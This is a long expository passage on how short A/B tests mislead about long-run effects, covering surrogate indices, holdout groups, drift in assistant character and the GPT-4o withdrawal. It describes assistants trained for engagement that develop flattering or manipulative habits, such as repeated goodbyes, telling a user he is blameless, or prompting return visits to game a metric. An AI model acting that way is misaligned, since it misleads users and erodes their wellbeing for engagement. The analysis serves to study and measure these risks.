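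Medical researchers call a similar problem biocreep. A non-inferiority trial can approve a drug that is slightly worse than the standard one, and the new drug may then become the standard for the next trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim et al., 2020) simulated four such trials in a row, with drugs 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original treatment. If 30% of patients in each group switched to the other group's drug, which blurs the comparison, even the drug that was 40% worse had a 7% chance of becoming the standard. To prevent this, *A victim of its own progress* (Lev, Borovoi et al., 2026) recommends basing the permitted loss of effectiveness partly on the older trials that compared the standard drug with a placebo.

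Biocreep is a risk but may not be common. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were, on average, slightly better than the standard ones. They concluded that a general decline was not imminent, although individual trials could still lead to the approval of worse treatments.

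How far a character drifts depends largely on whether successive changes point the same way. If each of eight releases raised a trait by 3%, the trait would end up about 27% higher. If each release instead moved it 3% up or down at random, the changes would partly cancel and the trait would typically end up about 8% from where it began. Training for engagement can push successive changes in the same direction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to earn heart-shaped "love" reactions. The version with a moderate weight on this goal earned 9.7% more love reactions than the baseline, and the version with a heavy weight earned 28% more. The assistant's tone became more cheerful, and reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

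The heavily weighted version also started saying goodbye over and over, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. The moderate version changed less obviously. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.0%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. If a company released the moderate version and then repeated the exercise, those habits would be part of the new baseline.

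A character's habits can also pass from one version to the next through the training data. Nie and colleagues found that training on prompts from the latest model's chats gave 10.6% more engagement depth than training on older chats, so a team has good reason to use recent ones. But chat models copy the style of earlier messages in a conversation. In one experiment, the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, even though the team had hidden emojis from the preference model so it could not reward them. Meta now removes such habits from its training prompts.

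Meta's figures contain two examples of gradual change. In one, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, with no single step larger than 7.4 points. The team could see the rise because it scored every version on the same measure, and regarded the change as an improvement. Most of these versions came before the launch, so the one-week tests were not the main cause.

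In the other example, annotators compared the early versions with their predecessors and with GPT-4o. From version 3 to version 7, each new version won only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons with the previous one, but the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 46.2%. Meta wanted this trend, but a harmful one could have built up in equally small steps. Meta reports no comparison with an outside model for the versions after launch.

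Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* recommends keeping a holdout group through many releases because the results of separate experiments don't simply add up. Ten gains of 1% need not make a gain of 10%. The industry workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe did not cover the combined effect of many changes, so its conclusions about single tests don't show how far a series of releases can drift. Multiplying Meta's eight lifts together would give a total gain of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Testing version 15 directly against version 7 would have shown whether those totals were right and how much the character had changed.

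## How often do short tests mislead about the same metric later?

An assistant's character can drift over many releases even when every test correctly measures the effect of a change. Tests can also be wrong about the later effect of a single change, but most of the professional experimenters at the 2026 workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe did not think it common for a change to raise a metric in the short run and lower it in the long run, or the reverse.

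Some published evidence supports short tests. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. Google researchers found in 2024 that short-run and long-run effects are usually in the same direction. At Netflix, the launch decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months in 95% of 200 tests.

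This evidence has gaps. Microsoft's criterion would miss an effect that began at a clear +2% and ended at −0.5% with a wide margin of error. Teams also tend to stop experiments with very large effects, good or bad, and keep long-running holdout groups for their most important launches. Platforms therefore know least about changes that looked bad early, some of which might have recovered. But the workshop's participants suspected that published work exaggerates how often effects reverse, because reversals make more interesting papers. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, so "rare" is the judgement of experienced practitioners rather than a measured rate.

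The participants also named exceptions. Games that push players hard to spend can earn more at first and then lose revenue as players leave. Pricing tests can mislead when people buy long before they use what they bought, as at Airbnb. If a pricing tool makes nights two months away cheaper, more bookings arrive during a short test, but hosts in the control group may sell the same nights later at a higher price. Effects can also reverse when a platform changes the quality or relevance of what it shows people, which is the exception closest to a change in an assistant's character.

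### How effects fade, reverse or build

People's response to a new version often changes as they gain experience with it, which Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, call user learning. In a novelty effect, the response is strong at first and fades as users get used to the change. In a primacy effect, users accustomed to the old version dislike or underuse the new one at first, and this reluctance fades. A simple curve can describe both:

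effect(t) = L + (S − L)e^(−t/k)

Here S is the effect at the start, L is the lasting effect and t is the number of days since the user first met the change. The decay time k is the number of days it takes for about 63% of the gap between S and L to close. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve of the same form to simulated short tests.

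A test normally gives the average effect over its whole length, which lags behind the current effect. The table shows this average for four invented changes.

| Type of change | S | L | k (days) | 7-day average | 14-day average | 28-day average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, gain shrinks | +5% | +1% | 7 | +3.5% | +2.7% | +2.0% |
| Novelty, gain reverses | +3% | −1% | 14 | +2.1% | +1.5% | +0.7% |
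| Primacy, loss reverses | −2% | +1% | 14 | −1.4% | −0.9% | −0.3% |
| Loss builds slowly | 0 | −1% | 43 | −0.08% | −0.15% | −0.26% |

In the first row, the test gets the direction right but can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the change makes an assistant warmer but less accurate, and managers will accept the lost accuracy only if daily use rises by at least 2%. After a week they would see a 3.5% gain and launch, although the lasting gain is half of what they required. One platform at the workshop ignores the first few days of data to avoid novelty effects, but dropping the first three days would lower this seven-day estimate only to about 3.0%. The participants agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision.

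The change in the second row starts to do damage around day 19, but its running average is still +0.7% at day 28 and stays positive until about day 55. A team that looked only at the fourth week would find an effect of −0.3%. The same experiment can support opposite decisions, depending on whether analysts use the running average or the latest week. The latest week is closer to the lasting effect, but it contains less data, so its estimate has a wider margin of error.

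The last row applies to retention. Participants reported that when a social network changes how it ranks content, the effect on daily active users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size, which corresponds to a k of about 43 days. A seven-day average would capture only about 8% of the lasting effect. If a change eventually reduced daily active users by one percentage point, the average loss in a one-week test would be 0.08 points. The standard error in the earlier example with 100,000 users per group was 0.22 points, so nobody would notice the loss. Subscriptions add a further delay because customers who pay monthly decide whether to renew only about once every 30 days, so a one-week test covers the renewal date of about a quarter of them.

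No one has published the corresponding decay time for a change in an assistant's character, and a week of data may not reveal it. For example, one change might have S = 3%, L = −1% and k = 60, and another S = 3%, L = +2.3% and k = 7. Their effects never differ by more than about 0.05 percentage points over the first seven days, but the first ends in a loss and the second keeps most of its gain. To tell them apart after a week, analysts would have to assume a decay time, perhaps from earlier experiments on similar changes.

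### Detecting a fading effect

Even a rapid change can be hard to establish statistically. Microsoft once replaced a button for Outlook.com on the msn.com home page with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks on the page rose by 4.7%, on the button by 28%, and on the button beside it by 27%. But the increase on the button shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe people kept clicking it because they expected Outlook.com, and that they may have tried the neighbouring button to see whether anything still worked. Microsoft stopped the test midway to avoid annoying users.

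A longer test would have shown that the 28% was temporary, but not that the clicks were a sign of confusion. Analysts who treated clicks as a benefit would have been wrong even on the first day.

The figures for total clicks were less clear than those for the button. The effect was significant on the first day, insignificant for the next few and significant again on the last. Grouping the results by each user's days of exposure made the decline easier to see, but anyone with five days of exposure in a short test is probably a keen user, so an apparent trend could come from comparing different people.

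Sadeghi and colleagues compare how much each group changes over time. In an invented example, treated users average 10.5 clicks in week 1 and 9.9 in week 4, while control users average 10.0 and then 9.8. The treated group fell by 0.6 and the control group by 0.2, so the estimated effect of user learning is a fall of 0.4. This estimate can be wrong if something else, such as a holiday, affects the two groups differently. When the estimated learning effect is significant, Sadeghi and colleagues usually recommend extending the test until the effect settles.

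An average taken over active users, like Meta's engagement depth, also misses the clicks lost when people quit. Simionato and colleagues imagine a streaming service that adds an advertisement between programmes. People click on the new ads at first, then ignore them, and some get fed up and quit. The researchers artificially added this pattern to 14 days of real click data from 41,768 users. In 100 simulations, the first-week gain in clicks averaged 0.32, and the estimated lasting effect among people who stayed was close to zero, at 0.02. But the estimated change in lifetime value, which counts all the clicks a user makes before leaving, was −0.70.

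The people in a short test also differ from those the launch will affect. Someone who opens an app every day will almost certainly appear in a one-week test, while someone who opens it once a month probably won't. If frequent users enjoy a new personality most, the test will overstate how well it suits everyone else.

### Google's test of ad blindness

Google ran long, carefully designed experiments to find out whether people who see many poor ads on its search page learn to ignore them, a habit called ad blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains that running an A/B test for months and watching the effect was not enough, because the immediate effect of extra ads on clicks also varies with the season and with other updates to the search engine. Even small variations could hide the slow change in users' habits.

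Google solved this by adding a post-period to its experiments. For several months, one group saw the changed ads and the other saw the usual ones. Then, in the post-period, both groups saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in their behaviour had to come from what they had seen before. In a hypothetical example, users who saw extra ads for three months click 5% less often than the control group once both groups see the normal number. That 5% is the learned effect, separated from the immediate effect of having more ads to click on.

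A post-period gives no result until the treatment has ended, so Google added a comparison that it could track daily. Each day it picked a new random set of users, showed them the changed ads for that day only, and compared them with users who had seen the changed ads throughout. Both groups saw the same ads that day, but only the second had been seeing them for a long time. Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in the browser, so it called the method "cookie cookie-day".

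Hohnhold and colleagues plotted how people's willingness to click responded to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. Each time, it moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and a single learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. Hohnhold and O'Brien found in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that the direction depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked on before. People learned to ignore ads after poor ones and became more willing to click after good ones.

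This learning was steady, yet it could reverse the effect on revenue. Suppose extra ads immediately raise revenue by 8%, and people's learned reluctance to click eventually reduces revenue by 10%. Revenue rises in a short test but ends about 3% lower, even though neither part of the effect changed direction. Google concluded that more ads did not mean more money in the long run, and it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. It says this was good for users and the business, but it didn't publish the revenue figures in either account. Google had already changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click.

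These studies usually took about three months, which was not always long enough. On mobile phones, the learned effects were still growing after many weeks. When the music service Pandora varied the number of ads its listeners heard, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

### Pinterest's shrinking gain

A large gain at Pinterest shrank but did not reverse. The company had added a badge, the small number on an app's icon, to its notifications. According to CXL's *Hold-Out Groups*, which draws on an account by the Pinterest engineer John Egan, the first A/B test showed 7% more daily active users. Egan wondered whether people would tire of the badges, so Pinterest withheld them from 1% of users when it released them to everyone else. Over the following year the gain fell to 2.5%, and a later product change raised it to 4%.

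Favouring badges on the basis of the short test was the right decision, but planning the year around 7% growth would have been a serious mistake. Egan recommends holdout groups of three to six months for very successful experiments, because a big win can lead a team to build its whole strategy on the same idea. OpenAI was in a similar position if training on user preferences had produced large gains in daily users, as the Wall Street Journal reported.

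The later rise to 4% is hard to interpret because Pinterest had improved the badges by then. The effect of the original badges might have kept fading. A long test of an AI assistant would have the same problem, because companies update the underlying models every few weeks or months.

Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports that the company's holdout groups have also uncovered sets of features that each did well in their own test but had a negative combined effect over several months. Each test may have been accurate for its own feature at the time.

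### When the direction changed

The clearest reversals come from tests of content quality. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube choose what to show people partly by predicting what they will click on, watch or share, and partly by scoring each item's quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in an earlier workshop on these scores often found that items with high predicted engagement had low quality.

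Facebook tested the value of its quality scores by removing some of them for a random group of users, called the minimal integrity holdout. The biggest effect came from no longer penalising clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (items shown to them). After two years they were less active than other users. The one-month figure comes from an internal Facebook document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how large the later fall was or when it began.

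YouTube made the opposite change when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but by three months viewing had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. This account comes from a business book that quotes a YouTube executive, who had reason to remember the changes that turned out well.

Facebook saw a similar pattern when it sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, in an experiment that lasted more than a year. They spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group, according to Sigerson and colleagues. One explanation is that people open an app less often when it sends fewer notifications, but gradually learn that the remaining ones are worth opening.

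Researchers at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately made its results less relevant. People had to refine their searches more to complete the same task, so they searched more, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. This experiment showed both faults together, because the number of searches was a poor measure of success from the first day and the damage to return visits took longer to appear.

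These cases suggest that short tests are biased against improvements in quality. YouTube would have rejected its demotion of trashy videos if it had required watch time to rise within three weeks, and Facebook would probably have gone back to sending more notifications under a similar rule. A company that rejects such a change never collects the later data that would prove the decision wrong.

Training or ranking for engagement doesn't always backfire later. Several platforms have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to return. When Facebook and Instagram ran such experiments in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. In an earlier Facebook test, the loss was 3% after ten days and still growing when the test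 ended. These results show that people can keep using a product more for a long time because it gives them what they tend to click on. But the engagement-ranked feeds also used quality scores, so the experiments didn't measure the effect of ranking for engagement alone.

### Does flattery behave like clickbait?

Flattery, like clickbait, can please or attract people immediately while giving them little of value. This is only an analogy, because none of these experiments changed an AI assistant's character. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. Similarly, a user might give a thumbs-up to an assistant that calls her essay brilliant, but stop trusting its praise after it has called every essay brilliant. If she then used the assistant less, the early gain would reverse,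 as it did in Facebook's holdout.

The analogy is weakest where users cannot discover that the assistant misled them. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline can see within a minute that the article doesn't match it, and a Bing user knows whether she found what she was looking for. A programmer would also notice if a flattering assistant kept approving code that failed to run. But if the assistant assures a man that his sister is entirely to blame for their quarrel, he may never find out that this is wrong. The assistant's agreement may even feel more valuable to him over time if fewer people in his life agree with him.

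The lasting effect on retention could therefore be negative among people who use an assistant for work they can check and positive among people who use it for reassurance. The average across all users might be close to zero and hide both effects.

The workshop's finding that reversals are rare is only limited reassurance for labs, because it covers changes to online platforms in general, including many adjustments to buttons, layouts and ranking. A change that makes an assistant more flattering may be one of the exceptions, but nobody has published enough long experiments on assistants' character to say how often the effects of such changes reverse.

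### The first reaction to GPT-5

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o. Many users protested, and within days Sam Altman said that paying customers could keep the old model. He wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI planned to monitor its usage before deciding when to retire it.

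The first-week protest fits two explanations equally well. Users may have been accustomed to GPT-4o's manner and would have come to like GPT-5 after a few weeks, as in the primacy example in the table. Or they may have had a lasting preference for a warmer assistant and would have stayed dissatisfied. Even the size and cause of the initial reaction are uncertain, because the protest came from users who cared enough to write, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in ability as well as character.

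When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still used the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this was about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. At first sight, the small share suggests a primacy effect that had faded within six months.

However, the figure is weak evidence for that. Only paying customers could choose GPT-4o, so most of the people in the denominator could not show that they preferred it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. GPT-4o was also no longer the default, and people often stay with a default they would not have chosen. Some people who liked GPT-4o may have stopped using ChatGPT and so not been counted.

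Some users clearly still preferred GPT-4o in February 2026. They were begging Altman to keep the model, and a few were building their own versions through OpenAI's programming interface. They found GPT-5.2 cold and complained about its safeguards against the kinds of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. Unfamiliarity with the replacement alone is unlikely to explain a preference that lasted six months, although these users were a small and unusually attached group. Their attachment doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good for them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users might grieve its loss as they would a friend's.

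After the protest, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, took users' preference for its warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant was. By February, users were comparing GPT-4o with something warmer than the model they had first objected to. The changes were a sensible response to unhappy customers, but they meant that OpenAI never learned what most of them would have thought of the original GPT-5 after six months.

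## Can a surrogate index predict the long-run effect?

A week of data may not show how an effect will develop, but companies also have records of what earlier users did in their first week and months later. A surrogate index uses these records to combine several early measurements into one prediction of a long-run outcome, so that analysts can estimate a long-run effect from a short test. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) is the standard account of the method.

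A lab might use a surrogate index to address either of the two faults in short engagement tests. If the test is too short, the lab could use a week of activity to predict retention at six months. It could also use the same week to predict users' later wellbeing, which engagement metrics don't measure, but that is much harder.

### How the method works

Analysts need two sets of data. The first comes from the new experiment and includes which version each user had and what they did in the first week (S), but not the later outcome (Y). The second includes both S and Y for past users, who need not have taken part in any experiment. Both sets also include characteristics fixed beforehand (X), such as age or previous use.

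Analysts first use the past data to fit a prediction rule:

h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average later outcome among past users with early measurements s and characteristics x. They then calculate h for every user in the new experiment and compare the two groups:

estimated long-run effect = (average of h in the treatment group) − (average of h in the control group)

In an invented example, a lab wants to predict whether someone will still use its assistant after six months. Its records give this rule:

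h = 0.20 + 0.06 × (active days in week one) + 0.01 × (kinds of task tried in week one)

A new version raises active days by 0.1 on average but lowers the number of kinds of task by 0.3. The estimated effect is 0.06 × 0.1 − 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points more retention at six months. The index weights each measure by how well it predicts six-month retention, so managers don't have to decide how much a fall in one matters against a rise in the other.

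### The three assumptions

The method gives the right answer if three assumptions hold. The first is random assignment, which a properly run A/B test satisfies by design.

The second, surrogacy, means that the change affects Y only through S. Once analysts know a user's early measurements and characteristics, knowing which version she had should not help them predict her later outcome. Using several measures makes this more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a school programme that raises earnings by improving pupils' mathematics, language and social skills. An index based only on mathematics scores would miss the gains from language and social skills.

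The third assumption, comparability, is that past users and test users with the same S and X have the same later outcomes on average. This would fail if, for example, people used to return to an assistant because it had solved a problem but now return because it praises them. A return visit would then no longer predict the same later outcomes.

Analysts can't check surrogacy or comparability with these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the version a person received and how that person fared later. They also need at least one experiment that ran long enough to measure the long-run outcome.

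### Predicting nine years of employment

Athey and colleagues used data from such an experiment. In the late 1980s, California ran a randomised trial of GAIN, a programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people had access to the programme and 1,040 did not. Over the next 36 quarters, or nine years, GAIN raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points and average earnings by $249 a quarter.

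The researchers set aside Riverside's long-run results and tried to predict them. They fitted the index on data from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The early measurements were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The table compares the index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will last.

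| Quarters of data used | Average effect on employment so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.9 points | +1.1 points |
| 3 | +10.4 points | +4.2 points |
| 6 | +11.7 points | +6.1 points |
| 12 | +10.8 points | +6.5 points |

With six quarters of data, the index's estimate was within 0.3 points of the true effect. The simpler method's estimate was almost twice the true effect because GAIN's effect was large at first and then faded. The index also predicted earnings well, estimating a gain of $239 a quarter.

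With only one quarter of data, the index greatly underestimated the programme's long-run effect. People in the programme later had an employment rate 5.2 percentage points higher than others in Riverside with the same early records, so those records did not capture most of the effect. With six quarters of data, this gap shrank to 0.4 points, which could easily have been chance.

Comparability failed the researchers' test even at six quarters. Employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than elsewhere among people with the same early records. The estimate probably held up because a difference that applies equally to the treatment and control groups cancels when analysts subtract one average from the other. A difference that depended on a person's early record would not cancel.

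This result is encouraging, but Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had all nine years of results. They also found that, without the surrogacy assumption, the effect on employment could have been anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so the early data alone could not show whether the programme helped. They therefore recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several similar experiments.

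### How the index can get the sign wrong

A change can improve an early measure that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In cancer research, for example, doctors may use tumour size as an early stand-in for survival. A drug that shrinks tumours could still shorten lives if it also damaged the heart.

Athey and colleagues describe a milder case in advertising. If past ads were informative, people who clicked on them were probably more likely to buy the product. A clickbait ad could attract many clicks without making anyone want the product, and an index based on clicks would then predict sales that don't happen. Adding time spent on the seller's site to the index would probably reduce the error, because people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

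The paradox could work like this for an assistant's character. Suppose a lab has measured users' wellbeing on a 100-point scale six months after their first week. In its past data, each extra active day in week one predicts 2 more points of wellbeing. A new version that flatters users adds 0.1 active days, but it also encourages bad decisions that directly lower users' wellbeing by an average of 0.5 points.

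index = 2 × 0.1 = +0.2 points

true effect = 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3 points

The index has the wrong sign even if each extra active day causes a 2-point rise in wellbeing, because it omits the 0.5 points of harm, which does not pass through active days. If active days do not affect wellbeing, and happier people just use the assistant more, the true effect is −0.5 points.

A bigger test would make the wrong answer look more certain. Suppose each group has 100,000 users, and active days have a standard deviation of 2. If the lab treats the figure of 2 points as known, the 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about 0.16 to 0.24, far from the true effect of −0.3. Participants in the industry workshop warned about this problem. Sigerson and colleagues report that surrogate indices often have much narrower intervals than the long-run metrics, and that these intervals don't account for error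 from false assumptions.

The error from a failure of surrogacy also has a formula. Leaving out X, and assuming that comparability holds, it is:

true effect − index = average of d(s) × ρ(s)(1 − ρ(s)) / (ρ(1 − ρ))

Here d(s) is the direct effect on people with early measurements s, ρ(s) is the share of those people who had the new version, and ρ is the share of all test users who had it. The fraction is close to 1 when it is hard to tell from the early measurements who had which version. This is true here because 0.1 of a day is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between users, so the index leaves out almost all of the harm.

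The lab can use the same formula to estimate how wrong the index could be. If the lab is confident that the direct effect is at most 0.1 points in either direction, the true effect is between about 0.1 and 0.3. If the direct effect could be as large as 0.5 points in either direction, the range is about −0.3 to 0.7. The lab would need evidence other than the index to set this limit on the direct effect.

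Adding more early measures to the index can help if they reflect the harm. Suppose users of the flattering version are less likely to ask another person's advice before a big decision, and past data link this to worse outcomes. If this measure accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 points of harm, the index becomes 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, which at least has the right sign. But adding a hundred more measures of usage might leave the index at +0.2.

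### Netflix's 200 tests

The largest published check of the method on a digital platform comes from the Netflix tests in which conclusions at two weeks and two months agreed about 95% of the time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, looked at 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. Their index predicted a metric's daily average over 63 days from its values on each of the first 14 days.

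Of the versions that the index would have selected for launch, 79% were significantly better than the control after 63 days, and none were significantly worse. The index selected 65% of all the versions that were significantly better.

The 95% agreement, the most reassuring of these results, is less impressive than it looks because most versions made no detectable difference. About 79% had no significant effect after 63 days, so always guessing "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The 95% figure may also be slightly too high. The index showed no significant effect for about 86.5% of versions, 7.5 points more than the full data did, so the two can't have agreed on more than about 92.5%.

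Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week tests can be worthwhile even if they miss a third of the improvements. A company would need to run about 53% more of them to find as many improvements as it would with two-month tests, but the shorter length could let it run up to four times as many. This reasoning suits small changes to recommendations, where the main harm from a mistake is a missed improvement. It suits changes to an assistant's character less well, because launching one seriously harmful version could outweigh many missed improvements.

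The prediction was also fairly easy. "Long term" meant two months, and the average being predicted included the first 14 of the 63 days. More importantly, the early measure and the later outcome were the same metric. The study therefore supports using an index to correct for a test that is too short, but provides no evidence that an index can predict harm the metric doesn't measure.

### Simple surrogates are hard to beat

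Many of the experts at the workshop preferred an autosurrogate, which is even simpler than Netflix's index. It is the short-run effect on the metric a company cares about, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. If past gains in daily users have typically halved by six months, analysts might multiply a new gain by 0.5. Participants broadly agreed that autosurrogates are often hard to improve on, though they mostly judged success by whether the company would make the same decision, which is easier to get right than the size of an effect.

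They also distrusted complicated indices because managers need to know why a number moved. If an index built from 200 measures falls and nobody can explain why, people stop believing it. At a lab, an unexplained fall of 0.2 points in predicted wellbeing would probably count for less in a launch meeting than a clear rise in daily use.

Simple surrogates work poorly in some cases. Monthly active users, for instance, has no short-term version that a test of less than a month could measure, and travel bookings are too rare for a short test to measure well. Participants also listed new products and radical changes to existing ones as difficult cases. Giving an assistant a new character may count as a radical change if it affects every conversation at once.

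For wellbeing, the obvious autosurrogate would be a survey at the end of the first week. It would detect some harms that don't appear in usage data. But people may well feel better in a week when an assistant keeps telling them they are right, so the survey could mislead in the same direction as the engagement figures.

### When past behaviour is a poor guide

An index fitted to ordinary usage records can also be wrong because the records reflect differences between people. Someone with a lot of free time is likely to use an app often both this week and six months from now. Persuading a busy person to open it once more this week won't give her more free time. Workshop participants gave this as a reason to expect bias, and people from media platforms doubted anyone could remove the bias completely.

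Pandora's long experiment with ads shows how hard it is to correct for such differences. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the number of ads that almost 35 million listeners heard over 21 months. The highest of the nine levels had more than twice as many ads as the lowest. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a one-month experiment would have found.

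The researchers then tried to estimate the long-run effect without the experiment. They applied several standard statistical methods to the 18 million listeners in the control group, whose exposure to ads varied for ordinary commercial reasons. Comparing the same people over 20 months overstated the effect on listening hours about threefold. Adding detailed controls for age, location and past listening gave worse estimates than a simple comparison.

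One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. People who listen all day use up the ads available to them and then hear fewer per hour. In the data, fewer ads go with more listening partly because heavy listening reduces the number of ads per hour.

For paid subscriptions, the observational methods got even the direction wrong. They suggested that more ads would reduce the number of people paying for the ad-free service, but in the experiment more ads led more people to subscribe.

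Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of ads directly, so they did not test a surrogate index. Their findings are still relevant to one, because an index learned from ordinary records also depends on comparing people who chose to behave differently. Researchers at Twitter found similar problems in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, which made four comparisons between randomised experiments and observational studies of users who had chosen a feature for themselves. The observational estimates had the opposite sign to the experimental ones in three of the four comparisons.

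A biased index may still be good enough for some decisions. Two organisations at the workshop said that, in A/B tests, effects on their observational indices closely tracked effects on long-term outcomes. However, participants cautioned that companies have few long experiments to check against, so these checks often have little power to detect a problem.

### Learning from experiments instead

Workshop participants preferred to use past experiments, where possible, to learn how early outcomes relate to later ones. Each experiment provides one short-run effect and one long-run effect. Analysts then check whether the changes that raised the early measure more also raised the later outcome more. Differences in free time matter much less here, because random assignment spreads people with a lot of free time evenly across both groups.

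The main difficulty is finding enough long-run experiments. Analysts need at least as many as the index has early measures, and usually far more, because most changes have small effects and each estimate contains a lot of chance error.

Chance can also make short-run and long-run effects look related when they aren't. Suppose a change does nothing, but the treatment group happens to contain slightly more keen users. That group will be more active both in the first week and at six months. Over many experiments, these accidents make it look as if raising early activity raises later activity. One solution is to split each experiment's users randomly in two, then measure the short-run effect in one half and the long-run effect in the other. The same accident is then unlikely to affect both measurements.

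Teams usually stop tests of obviously bad changes early, so a lab would have especially few past experiments that show how a harmful character affects people later.

Even a relation learned from experiments may not apply to a new kind of change. Participants generally thought that an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading for tests of ranking. Their example was metric gaming, in which a team raises an early measure in a way that breaks its connection with the outcome. A company might find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on day 60 as it did before.

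An assistant could game an index in a similar way without anyone intending it. If return visits in week one had correlated with later wellbeing, developers might train the model to encourage them. The model might then learn to end conversations with "tell me tomorrow how it went", which could raise return visits without improving wellbeing. The thumbs-up ratings for OpenAI's April 2025 update had a similar weakness. The more closely developers train a model on an index's components, the less they should trust the index to predict that model's long-run effect.

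### Changes that stay in place

The original method has another limitation for product changes. GAIN helped people find work for a limited time, and the method estimated what happened to them afterwards. A new character stays in place after the test, so early measurements can't capture the effects of flattery that users have not yet received.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each week with a flattering assistant lowers a user's wellbeing by 0.1 points, and 80% of any loss carries over to the following week. If the flattery stops after one week, the loss in week 10 is 0.1 × 0.8^9, or about 0.01 points. If it continues for all ten weeks, the loss in week 10 is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^10) / (1 − 0.8), or about 0.45 points. Even an index that measured wellbeing perfectly after the first week could predict the lasting effect of one week of flattery but miss most of the harm from ten.

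*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to deal with this by predicting in steps and allowing the new version to keep having an effect at each step. In the invented model, the lab would use the first few weeks of the test to estimate both the weekly loss of 0.1 and the carry-over of 80%, then repeat the calculation up to week 10.

In two experiments at the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this method reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler approaches, one of which assumed that the effect would stay constant. This improves forecasts of a metric that a company already tracks. But the method assumes that measurements taken partway through capture everything about the earlier treatment that matters later. If a user's false belief is growing and none of the measurements reflect it,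 the forecast will miss the harm at every step.

Data from the delivery company DoorDash confirm that the usual assumptions can fail in practice. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 196 of the company's past experiments and found that treatment effects followed a different trend over time from the metrics themselves. If surrogacy and comparability had both held, and the relations had been linear, the trends should have been the same. A difference this large would arise by chance only about 2 times in 100,000.

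Hartog and colleagues therefore predicted long-run effects directly from the short-run effects in past experiments. For a new test, their method finds the past experiments whose effects developed most similarly during the first 20 days and uses them to predict the effect on day 55. The method avoids the surrogacy assumption, and its predictions were substantially more accurate than those of two simplified versions of the surrogate index. They could not compare it with a full index because they had only daily averages for each group, not data on individual users.

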